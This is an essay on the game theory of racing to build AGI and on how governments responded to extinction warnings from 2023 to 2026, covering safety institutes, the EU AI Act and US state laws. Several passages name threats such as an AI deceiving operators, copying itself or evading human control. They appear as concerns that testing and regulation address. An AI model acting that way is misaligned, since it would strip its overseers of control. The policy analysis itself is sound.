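Two labs are close to AGI, and each has to decide whether to deploy it first. The prize, V, is the value of an AGI that works safely. The leader, meaning the lab that deploys first, pays a cost of entry, I. The follower gets a share of the prize, S. The AGI turns out safe with probability π. If it doesn't, each lab suffers a loss, D, and the follower suffers it in full, because an AGI that nobody controls is as dangerous to the lab that waited as to the lab that built it. The expected payoffs are:

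Leader: (1−S)πV − (1−π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1−π)D

A lab wants to deploy first once leading is worth more than following. Subtracting the follower's payoff from the leader's leaves (1−2S)πV − I. The expected loss, (1−π)D, appeared in both payoffs, so it cancels. Setting the difference to zero gives the racing threshold, the smallest prize for which deploying first beats letting the rival do it:

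V = I / ((1−2S)π)

Whether deployment is worth anything in itself is a separate matter. For that, the leader's payoff has to be above zero, which requires a prize larger than the break-even threshold:

V = (I + (1−π)D) / ((1−S)π)

Suppose that the cost of entry is 1, the winner takes everything (S = 0) and the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe. The racing threshold is then 1.25, however large D is, while the break-even prize is 3.75 if D is 10 and 6.25 if D is 20. If the prize is 3 and D is 10, the leader expects to lose 0.6 and the follower 2. If D is 20, the leader expects to lose 2.6 and the follower 4. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe leaves both labs worse off, but leading beats following by 1.4 in either case, so each lab would still rather lead.

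Tan calls the range of prizes between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because labs there deploy even though they expect to lose by it. Its width, the break-even threshold minus the racing threshold, is 2.5 when D is 10 and 5 when D is 20. (Tan's paper subtracts in the opposite order, which gives a negative number, but he is right that the region grows with D.) So in this version of the model, a worse catastrophe doesn't change how willing the labs are to deploy, but it makes more of their deployments mistakes.

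A warning can change a reader's view of how bad a catastrophe would be (D) or how likely it is (which changes π). Raising a lab's estimate of D from 10 to 20 leaves its racing threshold unchanged. Lowering its estimate of π from 0.8 to 0.4, for its rival as well as itself, raises the threshold from 1.25 to 2.5, because a prize it will probably never collect is worth less. Warnings about likelihood therefore do deter racing in this model, but only by making the prize worth less, and that effect is far too weak. With D at 10, the same change in π raises break-even from 3.75 to 17.5. The 2023 statement warned of extinction but gave no probability, so a reader could easily have come away with a larger D and the same π.

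Tan argues that "warning shots", the limited AI disasters that some people expect to shock the industry into caution, wouldn't slow the race unless they were bad enough for governments to change the payoffs. He reasons that they would raise everyone's estimate of D. But this doesn't seem to fit one of his examples, an AI that cuts power to hospitals to balance the electricity grid. Engineers would learn from that mostly how easily AI systems go wrong. That would change their estimate of π, which by Tan's formula would hold labs back a little.

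### The saviour premium

The two labs have so far been equally safe, and each has known it. Founders of AI labs seldom think that of their competitors. Tan therefore lets a lab believe that its own AGI would be safe with probability π_self and its rival's with a lower probability, π_rival. If the winner takes everything, leading now beats following by:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

D no longer cancels, and it counts in favour of deploying. The term D(π_self − π_rival) is the saviour premium, the extra reason to be first that comes from thinking oneself safer than one's rival. The racing threshold becomes:

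V = (I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

If the lab rates its own chance of safety at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.7, the threshold is 0.625 when D is 5, half what it was without the premium. When D is 10, the threshold is zero, so the lab would deploy an AGI with no commercial value just to keep the rival from deploying first. A lab that fears catastrophe more therefore deploys sooner, even if its intentions are entirely good.

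The premium depends on what the lab believes, so if two labs each believe they are the safer one, both thresholds fall, even though at most one lab is right. Tan cites Amodei, Musk and Altman as leaders who have justified speed in this way, and several of the founders in the previous section reasoned similarly. People who publicly call one lab reckless may also give the others a reason to hurry, because such criticism can raise the premium. If a lab's estimate of its rival drops from 0.7 to 0.6, a D of 5 is enough to lower the lab's own threshold to zero.

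As evidence, Tan points out that the United States and China sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were raising the alarm. That fits his model, but both countries could also have ignored the experts and sped up because the prize looked bigger every year. A test would need to distinguish labs that race because of the danger from labs that race regardless of it.

### Would the rival deploy if the lab waited?

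Tan compares leading with following but leaves out the case in which both labs wait, because he takes the race to be already under way and the rival's acceleration to be the default. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this assumption. They allow that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and add that each side can influence what the other does.

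Adding one number to Tan's model shows how much depends on this. Let q be the chance that the rival deploys if the lab waits, and suppose that otherwise nobody deploys and both labs end with nothing gained or lost. With equally safe labs and S = 0, the threshold for deploying becomes:

V = (I + (1−q)(1−π)D) / π

Let q be the probability the lab assigns to its rival going ahead, and D the size of the catastrophe. The threshold equals Tan's racing threshold when q is 1 and the break-even threshold when q is 0. At q = 0.5, it is 2.5 when D is 10 and 3.75 when D is 20. A larger catastrophe deters the lab more whenever the lab has any doubt that its rival will go ahead.

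The saviour premium changes too. The lab now compares the chance of disaster if it deploys, 1−π_self, with the chance if it waits, q(1−π_rival). With the earlier beliefs of 0.8 and 0.7, these are 20% and q times 30%, which are equal when q is two thirds. A larger D makes the lab hurry if it thinks its rival is more likely than that to deploy, and holds it back if it thinks the rival is less likely to. A lab that rated its own safety at 95% would hurry at any q above one sixth. Two labs can therefore believe the same warning and do opposite things, because they differ in how likely they think the rival is to deploy or in how highly they rate their own safety.

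Two lab heads have said publicly that their choice would depend on their rivals'. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Amodei said that he would prefer that and that it would be better for the world, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". A lab head risks little by favouring a pause that he doesn't expect to happen. Still, a player in Tan's race has no reason to want even a pause that everyone joins, unless he thinks the danger outweighs the prize.

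*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with these remarks and asks why such an agreement is hard. In its model, two firms advance a dangerous technology, and each can stop permanently at any time. While either firm is still advancing, a disaster could wipe out both firms' profits. The chance of this per unit of time, called the hazard, depends on how advanced the leading firm is. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard disappears and they keep earning from what they have already built.

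When the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, a firm keeps going whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other stops. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, both stop. A firm whose rival has quit has no one to keep up with, so beyond a certain point it prefers to quit too. The rival can predict this, so it is willing to stop first.

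In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a greater danger shortens the race. In one example, a firm's profits grow at rate α as its own technology advances, while the hazard starts at λ and grows at rate κ. Both firms stop at time ln(α/λ)/κ. If α is 0.5 and κ is 0.4 a year, doubling the initial hazard from 0.1 to 0.2 brings the stop forward from about 4.0 years to 2.3. The result is the reverse of Tan's because a firm that stops in this model makes its rival stop too, which ends the danger, whereas in Tan's model the rival continues and the danger is unchanged.

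Fudenberg and Koh sketch an exception in their conclusion. If existing technology continues to threaten everyone after development stops, then raising the hazard by the same amount at every level of technology makes the race longer, because the firms have less of a future to protect. They call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. It suggests that telling lab heads that catastrophe is probably already unavoidable is a poor way to make them careful.

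### Trust and transparency

Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. The firm may also suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. The outcome then depends on how confident each firm is that the other is rational, which they call trust.

When trust is low, if one firm stops, its rival probably won't follow, so both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium (a pattern of behaviour from which neither firm would gain by departing alone). At intermediate trust, there are at least two equilibria. In one, rational firms both stop immediately. In another, they race for ever because neither is willing to stop first. When trust is high, a firm gains by stopping first if its rival seems unlikely to do so. An endless race between two rational firms then becomes unlikely, though still possible. If the odds that the rival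 is rational are twice the odds at which the high-trust zone begins, the probability of such a race is at most a quarter.

Whether faster news helps depends on how the firms try to stop. If one firm stops first and hopes that its rival will notice and follow, fast news clearly helps. If the firms agree to stop on the same day, each is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other really stopped. Fast news means that a firm loses little by cheating this way, but if both cheat, neither stops.

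If time is measured in years, Fudenberg and Koh's illustrative figures imply that racing would lead to disaster after one year on average. Suppose a firm gives its rival only a 10% chance of being rational. If news of a stop takes two years to arrive on average, the two firms can still manage to stop together. If it takes one year, they race for certain. If it takes six months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the prospects improve again. Such low trust is enough only because these figures make racing so dangerous. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make a race more likely before a larger one made it less likely.

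Tan reaches a similar view of monitoring through different reasoning. A lab that can verify that its rival is years from AGI can ignore the rival and take its time, but a lab that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

The oldest result about information in this literature comes from a model of AI races that Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published in 2016. Bova, Müller and Harack restate it in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if the team wins. Safety slows a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the highest score wins. Enmity (e) measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. At e = 1, the two are equally bad.

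Suppose that all the teams know each other's capabilities and the best team leads the second by a gap, Δ. The second team will cut its safety as long as winning is worth more to it than losing. Winning is worth its own safety level, and losing is worth (1−e) times the leader's, where e is the level of enmity between teams. The second team therefore stops cutting when the two values are equal. The leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps it in front, which is Δ/e, or 1 if the gap is larger than e. With a gap of 0.2, the winner's AI has a 20% chance of being safe if enmity is 1, and a 40% chance if enmity is 0.5.

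Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the overall risk of disaster can be higher when teams know more about their position in the race. In the formula, a leader who discovers a rival close behind cuts its safety to match the gap. A lab that issues a warning by describing what its unreleased model can do also tells its rivals where they stand, as Ding worried Anthropic's announcement of Mythos would do.

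Enmity also distinguishes two kinds of warning that are easy to confuse. Hearing that a rival's victory would be a calamity raises a lab's e and lowers safety, while hearing that an uncontrolled AI would be much worse than any rival's victory lowers e and raises safety. This is close to Karnofsky's distinction between the competition frame and the caution frame, and in this model the caution frame increases safety, as he hoped.

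### When a large enough danger favours restraint

Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, also found that a large danger can restrain a race. They started from the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. As Tan describes their result, once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first, mutual restraint becomes stable, meaning that neither side gains by breaking it alone. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race begins, while his describes a race in progress. But the timing matters less than whether each side still responds to the other, which two labs can do at any stage before one of them deploys.

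*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the danger required. In its model, two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. If a racing state wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the superintelligence. A pausing state avoids this risk but is less likely to win. The harm from losing control, C, is measured in units of the value of a safe victory, so C = 3 means a catastrophe three times as bad as a safe victory is good.

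Roussel and colleagues' formulas give two thresholds for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race where a small lead counts for a lot. Once C exceeds about 1.6, a state does best to pause if its rival pauses, and once C exceeds about 8.9, it does best to pause even if its rival races. Below 1.6, both states race. Between the two thresholds, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each state expects the other to do. A warning that raised C from 1 to 3 would therefore not stop the race by itself, but it would allow an agreement to pause to hold where it would previously have collapsed. When one state is well ahead, the leader pauses within a certain range of C while the laggard races to overtake it.

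The danger doesn't cancel out here because a state's choice changes the chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses removes the risk that would come from its own victory, while the follower in Tan's model has no effect on the risk.

The figure of 1.6 is probably too optimistic, because the formulas assume that if both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence safely and collects the prize. That is closer to very careful development than to a halt. If a real halt left the prize unclaimed, and a state counted that as worth nothing, it would gain by cheating until C passed about 5.7. Two of the seven authors also hold positions at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper cites the warnings of 2023 and opinion polls as signs that the perceived value of C is rising. But the polls measure the public's fears, and the model depends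 on the fears of whoever decides whether to race.

Greater danger may also make firms more willing to share the winnings. Bova and colleagues add a "windfall clause" to the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The clause requires the winner to give away much of any enormous profit, and it takes effect only if every firm signs. It makes losing less bad, so firms cut fewer corners on safety. The researchers found that firms gain most from signing when the competition is most dangerous.

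### An experiment on falling behind

Real people may not calculate as the players in all these models do. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and put them in pairs, with each person running an imaginary company in a technology race. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved the company one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won a bonus worth £2.

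A winner might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but players in both groups chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The groups differed by only 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers also predicted that people's taste for risky gambles would affect how often they chose Unsafe, but found no sign that it did. The 10% group, added later, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This was about a third of a standard deviation more than the other groups, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance.

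The study's other findings are exploratory, so they deserve less confidence than a confirmed prediction. The best predictor of a player choosing Unsafe was that the opponent had just done so. In a simple regression, the odds of choosing Unsafe were then about 2.4 times as high. In a fuller regression, they were about 1.8 times as high for players who had just chosen Safe themselves and were in an average position in the race.

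The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. In the fullest regression, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter (p = 0.048), but only if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. Without a control for the player's opening move, the p-value is 0.11. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, leaders were estimated to be slightly more likely than laggards to choose it again. The data better support the claim that people copy a rival's risks than the claim that they take risks because they are losing.

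The experiment can't show whether a loss that everyone shares drops out of a player's decision, because only the winner bore the risk. The stakes were also only a few pounds. But a private risk should deter players more than a shared one, and raising it from 60% to 90% had no visible effect, while the opponent's last move had a large effect. If executives are anything like these players, evidence that a rival is holding back may slow them more than another warning of catastrophe.

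### Why a regulator counts differently

To measure how far a race departs from what would be best for everyone, Tan uses a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses on behalf of all the players. The planner adds the leader's payoff to the follower's, which gives πV − 2(1−π)D − I, and deploys only if the total is above zero. The planner's threshold is therefore:

V = (I + 2(1−π)D) / π

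The loss counts twice because two labs suffer it. The table compares the thresholds with I = 1, S = 0 and π = 0.8. For the saviour premium, the lab puts its rival's chance of safety at 0.7.

| Loss to each lab (D) | Racing threshold | Racing threshold with saviour premium | Lab's own break-even | Planner's threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 0 | 3.75 | 6.25 |
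| 20 | 1.25 | Below 0 | 6.25 | 11.25 |

Suppose everyone reads a warning and adds one unit to their estimate of D. The planner's threshold rises by 0.5. The threshold of a lab that thinks itself no safer than its rival doesn't change, and that of a lab with the saviour premium falls by 0.125. All three believe the warning equally. Their thresholds move differently because the loss can cancel when a racing lab chooses between its own deployment and its rival's, but not when the planner chooses between deployment and none.

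A regulator with authority over both labs is in roughly the planner's position, but it is also responsible for people Tan leaves out. If a third party with no stake in the prize would suffer the same loss as each lab, the threshold at D = 10 rises from 6.25 to 8.75, and a real government is responsible for millions of such people. But many of them would gain from safe AGI, for example through better medicine, and a regulator that counted those gains would accept deployment sooner. So regulators aren't necessarily more cautious than labs, but a larger D makes this kind of regulator more cautious, whatever its starting point.

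The table also shows why good intentions aren't enough. At D = 10, a lab that refused to race and deployed only when it expected to gain would go ahead with any prize above its own break-even of 3.75, while the planner would require a prize above 6.25.

Gan estimates the gap between a racing lab and a common rule by asking how much an extra month of delay must reduce the cumulative hazard before the decision-maker accepts it. With his illustrative numbers, the required reduction is 0.25 percentage points under a common rule for three labs and 8.3 for a racing lab. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of the 8.3, the lab's neglect of the danger to its rivals for 0.5, and the contest for the prize for the remaining 7.5. The chance of catastrophe is 75% under racing, an assumption taken from a published scenario, and 6% under the common rule. The contest's share of that difference depends on which cause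 one removes first, and averages about 65% over the two orders.

In principle, a regulator could change the labs' payoffs instead of setting the deployment date. If only the leader must pay a penalty for an unsafe deployment, the penalty doesn't cancel out, and Tan calculates that a penalty of 2D would raise the lab's threshold to the planner's. He concedes that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of global ruin, though a smaller sum would still help. The lab would have to forfeit the collateral for deploying without a safety certificate, because a catastrophe might leave nobody to collect it. Sharing the prize also helps in the model, where guaranteeing the follower 40% raises the racing threshold from 1.25 to 6.25 at D = 10.

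Requiring more safety work helps less than one might hope, because labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster. In Gan's model, when every lab spends 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, compared with 6% under a common rule on speed. These results assume that the regulator has authority over every lab in the race. A government with a serious rival abroad has to guess what that rival will do if the government waits, and may then start racing too.

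## What did governments do in response to the warnings?

Politicians heard warnings about superintelligence long before they acted on them. Bostrom's book came out in 2014, Altman publicly asked for regulation in 2015, and Musk says he tried to warn President Obama the same year. No major government founded a safety institute or drafted a law as a result. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and within about a year Britain had held an international summit on AI safety, the US president had signed an executive order, and the European Union (EU) had agreed on a law with special duties for the most powerful models.

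The warnings alone were therefore not enough to make governments act, and ChatGPT might have prompted action without them. Some regulators were responding mainly to chatbots. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023 because of privacy concerns and the lack of age checks. The rules on generative AI that China issued that July mostly concern the content chatbots produce and the data behind them. Neither regulator was trying to stop an AI from escaping human control or helping someone make a bioweapon. No AI had yet caused a disaster of that sort, so forecasts probably prompted the 2023 measures that do address one.

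### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It said that if the labs didn't agree quickly, governments should "step in and institute a moratorium." The labs did not pause, and no government imposed a moratorium.

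The signatories also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of powerful systems and large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated material, audits, liability for harm, and public money for safety research, but these requests got less attention. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said a key goal was "to mainstream the conversation about policymaking and regulation" (China Daily, 2023), and the letter met that goal within a month.

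Twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the EU's AI Act, responded to the pause letter with *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They disagreed with some of the pause letter's "more alarmist statements" but accepted its core message that AI needed significant political attention. They promised rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products depend, and asked European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and President Biden to convene a global summit.

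The twelve also said that the rapid improvement of AI and "widespread public access" to it had made them stop and think. So by their own account, ChatGPT and its rivals influenced them before the pause letter did. The letter gave them a reason to say publicly that the draft law needed more, but they ignored its main demand, which was for a pause.

### Britain's taskforce, summit and institute

Rishi Sunak's government announced Britain's AI taskforce in a foreign policy review on 13 March 2023, shortly before the pause letter, and gave it £100 million in April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* shows that ministers then wanted "sovereign" British capabilities, broad adoption of AI, and a competitive position in an industry that might triple productivity growth. They planned to spend the money on computing infrastructure and public service procurement. They also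 wanted AI to be safe, largely so that businesses and the public would be confident enough to use it.

The emphasis had changed by 18 June, when the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* made safety research a key focus for the coming months. AI companies promised the taskforce early or priority access to their models. Hogarth, the new chair, had warned about the race to "God-like" AI in the Financial Times that April and called for slowing it. *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who worry about AI, quotes his appeal for staff, which describes the same £100 million as money "to spend on AI safety."

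ChatGPT is a poor explanation for this change, since it was about as famous in April as in June. In between, Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street, the G7 leaders discussed AI in Hiroshima, and the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. The UK government announced the summit eight days after the statement. *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, the government's announcement, refers to the experts who had warned "last week" that AI could endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons.

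Britain announced the international summit only eight days after the statement, so the idea probably didn't come from the statement. Ministers also had other reasons for hosting it. They were looking for a role for Britain in the world, and in the same announcement they boasted that leaving the EU let Britain act faster and that the American software company Palantir would make Britain its European headquarters for AI development. But the government could have hosted a summit on AI and growth, and the warnings are the best explanation of why it chose safety.

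The most direct evidence is *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), which announced the safety institute. Sunak read out the extinction statement in full and argued that because so many of the biggest developers were themselves warning of these risks, "leaders have a responsibility to take them seriously, and to act." The signatures of Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who kept racing to develop AI, were therefore part of his stated reason for oversight.

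Sunak hedged a good deal. He told the public not to lose sleep over extinction, and said some experts thought it would never happen. His answer was "not to rush to regulate", because nobody could "write laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand." The government would build its own capacity to test models first. (His government had already chosen a light approach in a white paper that March, so the extinction statement didn't create his reluctance to legislate, though it may have given him a more dignified reason for it.)

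At the summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU agreed on a text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models, and named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as one source of it. The declaration also covers bias, privacy and fairness. It doesn't use the word "extinction" or bind anyone to specific action. Still, the 28 governments probably wouldn't have agreed to a sentence about AI failing to do what humans want if people hadn't spent twenty years worrying about it.

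*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the new body, gives both causes. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, opened it by calling ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity." She then quoted I. J. Good, whose 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion led to many of the later warnings, as saying that it is sometimes worth taking science fiction seriously. The institute's four testing priorities were misuse, harm to society, the security of the systems, and loss of control. To assess loss of control, staff would check whether systems could deceive human operators, replicate themselves, or adapt to human attempts to intervene.

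According to the same paper, the institute was "not a regulator", would not certify any system as safe, and was not responsible for deciding whether a company should release a model. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the taskforce's original work on British capabilities and new public sector uses would stay in the science department.

### Biden's executive order

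Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October, two days before the summit. Its introduction lists the dangers of irresponsible AI use as fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs, weaker competition and threats to national security, and does not include human extinction among them.

The warnings' influence is easier to see in the definitions. The order created a category called the "dual-use foundation model" for models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Its three examples of such threats are help with weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks, and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The last is close to what Yudkowsky and Bostrom had been describing. Fortune (2023) reported that leading developers would have to share their safety test results with the government.

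Fortune also repeated a popular story that traces the order to a *Mission: Impossible* film Biden had watched, in which the villain is a rogue AI. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said that if Biden hadn't been worried before, "he saw plenty more to worry about." But the film came out in July, when work on the order was already under way, and Fortune noted that the technology had alarmed Biden earlier. Drezner, in *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated*, quotes another account from Reed, in which Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog and had heard software copy a person's voice from three seconds of recording.

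AI could already cause those harms. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had bigger fears, also discussed regulation with Biden and Vice President Harris in May, according to Roose. But the dangers listed in the order match Reed's version better than theirs. Apart from that one definition, forecasts of extinction probably influenced Biden's order less than they influenced the other big measures of late 2023.

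The order also led to an American counterpart of the British institute. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) that the institute would develop standards and test advanced models. A year later the department reported that it had staffed the institute and assembled a consortium of about 280 members. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI rules, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. The American institute continued after the revocation, but both it and the British institute later changed their names and missions.

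### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, so the 2023 warnings can't have caused it. As *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) points out, that was before ChatGPT brought AI to a mass audience. The proposal came out of several years of work on gaps in existing law, and civil rights campaigners had pressed for binding rules. It sorted AI by use, so software for screening job applicants would face stricter rules than a spam filter.

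Even the idea of separate rules for general-purpose AI came before the pause letter. The Council, which represents the member states, included a section on it in the position it adopted on 6 December 2022. ChatGPT had been out for less than a week by then, and officials had been drafting for months.

In 2023, the Act gained a stricter tier for the most powerful models, which it calls "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this tier if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), and that GPT-4 and similar models already qualify. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks. According to the legal text on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* page, they must also evaluate a model before first putting it on the market, including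 by trying to make it misbehave, and protect it against cyberattack. They also have to report serious incidents.

The explanatory text at the front of the Act links this tier to the warnings. The European Commission's *Recital 110* repeats the Bletchley phrase "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" word for word in its list of systemic risks, and credits it to "international approaches". The list also includes weapons of mass destruction and models that copy themselves or train other models. ChatGPT had done none of these things in 2023. The largest disaster the recital describes, a chain reaction that harms an entire city, field of activity or community, is far smaller than extinction.

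In her State of the Union address to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023, von der Leyen (2023) endorsed the extinction statement and quoted it in full. She spoke of a "narrowing window of opportunity" to guide AI and urged members to adopt the AI Act as soon as possible. The law was already in its final negotiations, so her speech is better evidence of how respectable the warning had become than of its effect on the law's text.

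Lobbying mostly pushed for lighter rules. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how President Macron openly campaigned for exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral, and how large technology companies applied pressure both publicly and covertly. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had argued to EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems shouldn't count as high-risk. Lobbying can explain why the duties are lighter than some members of the European Parliament wanted, but it does little to explain why the rules include a tier for systemic risk.

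These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the timetable in DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. In July 2025 the EU published a code of practice on how to meet them. Every signatory must examine four risks, one of which is loss of control. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

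The focus on general-purpose models leaves a gap, because a tool can be dangerous without being general. Tools that design proteins, for example, could help someone make a biological weapon. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines one of these tools and concludes that its developer seems to have no duty under the current rules to restrict access to it. The most famous warnings are about a machine that can do everything, so a law that follows them closely can miss dangerous tools with a narrower use.

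### The American states

The measure that most obviously grew out of the warnings was a California bill, SB 1047, which failed. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety had published the extinction statement nine months earlier, and its lobbying arm was one of the bill's official sponsors, the outside groups that back a bill in the legislature. Hinton and Bengio also supported it.

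SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down completely and, from 2026, a yearly independent audit. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a weapon it helped to make or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have fined the developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. The maximum fine for a first violation would have been at least $10 million for any covered model.

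OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Leaders at OpenAI and Google had signed the extinction statement. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

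Exactly a year later Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they handle catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It omits the first bill's audits, shutdown requirement and ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

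SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The routes it lists include a model "evading the control" of its developer or user. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe more likely. Legislators thinking only about ChatGPT's known faults would have had no reason to write these provisions.

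New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Starting on 1 January 2027, the act requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026) that the state has opened registration for these developers.

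Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which resembles the other two and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, also included an audit requirement.

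There is a strong case that warnings helped cause the state laws. An organisation known for the warnings helped write the first bill, the same senator revised it, and other states adopted much of the result. ChatGPT's success made such bills politically possible, but it doesn't explain their subject. Companies influenced what remained in the bills, and the small fines show how much. A fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the $500 million threshold.

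### What the measures changed

The pause letter's list of requests is a rough measure of governments' progress. A match in the table doesn't prove that the letter caused the policy. Concern about fake images, for instance, would probably have led to watermarking anyway.

| Request in March 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| A pause of at least six months, by moratorium if necessary | No government imposed one |
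| Authorities dedicated to AI | The EU has an AI Office; New York's law creates an office in its financial regulator |
| Tracking of powerful systems and computing power | Developers must notify the EU of models above its threshold; Trump revoked Biden's reporting rules |
| Watermarking | The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content |
| Audits | Illinois requires them from 2028 |
| Liability for harm | Newsom vetoed SB 1047; the Commission dropped its proposed AI liability law in 2025 |
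| Public money for safety research | Britain's institute began with £100 million |

The institutes have tested some models before release, which no government was doing in 2022. At Bletchley, governments and frontier companies agreed to work together on safety testing, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* presented the institute as Britain's contribution. In late 2024, the British and American institutes published the results of joint pre-release tests of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1.

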